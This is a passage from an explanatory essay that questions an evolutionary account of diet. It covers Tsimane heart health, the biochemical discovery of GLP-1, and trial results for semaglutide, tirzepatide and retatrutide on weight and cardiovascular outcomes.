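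The gap is enormous, but it doesn't show which part of Tsimane life protects their arteries. They are active for much of the day, smoke little, and eat mainly rice, plantain, manioc and corn, with little fat. Their LDL cholesterol is low, perhaps partly because of their genes and the intestinal worms that many of them carry. McGrosky and colleagues note that the Tsimane use an unusual amount of energy at rest but not in activity, and that earlier research linked this to their immune systems. An American who copied the diet and the walking but not the worms might get only some of the benefit.

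Calcium is also a proxy for heart attacks. The result is still a useful clue, because trials and genetic studies have separately shown that lower LDL cholesterol prevents heart disease. But a doctor couldn't determine from the scans alone whether to recommend plantains, walking or a cholesterol drug.

### A drug that reduces hunger

GLP-1 drugs came from the kind of detailed biochemistry that the essay advises people to ignore. In the 1960s researchers found that sugar raises insulin more when people swallow it than when doctors inject it into a vein, which suggested that the gut releases a signal. In the 1980s biologists studying the gene for another hormone, glucagon, found that the gene also encodes GLP-1. After a meal the gut releases GLP-1, which makes the pancreas produce more insulin when blood sugar is high.

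Natural GLP-1 breaks down within minutes, so chemists had to find longer-lasting versions to use as medicines. The first reached patients in 2005 and was a copy of a similar molecule in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. Companies developed these drugs for diabetes. Experiments in animals and people showed that GLP-1 also reduces appetite, and patients in diabetes trials lost weight, so companies began testing higher doses to treat obesity.

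| Drug | Trial results published | Length | Average weight loss on the drug | Average weight loss on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 2021 | 68 weeks | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| Tirzepatide, highest dose | 2022 | 72 weeks | 20.9% | 3.1% |

Tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone, and a 2025 trial comparing the two drugs directly confirmed that it works better. Retatrutide imitates a third hormone too. In December 2025 its maker, Eli Lilly, reported an average weight loss of 28.7% after 68 weeks at the highest dose, in people who also had knee arthritis. For a person who weighs 100 kg, these drugs take off several times as much weight as 300 minutes of exercise a week.

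People on these drugs lose weight mainly because they eat much less. If low food intake alone made the body store fat, the drugs should eventually stop working, yet most people who keep taking them stay well below their starting weight. The author could reply that GLP-1 is one of the signals that tell the body it has eaten, so the body responds as if food were plentiful. That may be roughly true, but someone who knew only that humans evolved as hunter-gatherers couldn't have found the hormone or guessed that imitating it would cause more weight loss than walking.

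A year after they stopped taking semaglutide, participants in an extension of the 2021 trial had regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. This supports the essay's view that the body resists weight loss. Many people may also need the drug for life, so harms that are rare or slow to appear matter more than they would for a short course.

Even a large weight loss didn't guarantee that patients would live longer or have fewer heart attacks. In a trial of about 10,000 people, those taking sibutramine, an older drug that reduced appetite in a different way, had 16% more heart attacks, strokes and related events. After that result, the drug lost its approval in Europe and left the American market in 2010. A trial of diet and exercise in 5,145 people with type 2 diabetes also produced lasting weight loss, but hadn't significantly reduced heart attacks and strokes after almost ten years.

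Semaglutide did better in the SELECT trial, published in 2023, which enrolled 17,604 people who had heart disease and were overweight but didn't have diabetes. Over about three years, 6.5% of those on semaglutide had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 8.0% on placebo. A later analysis found that the benefit hardly depended on how much weight a patient had lost, so the drug probably protects the heart partly in ways other than weight loss, perhaps by reducing inflammation.
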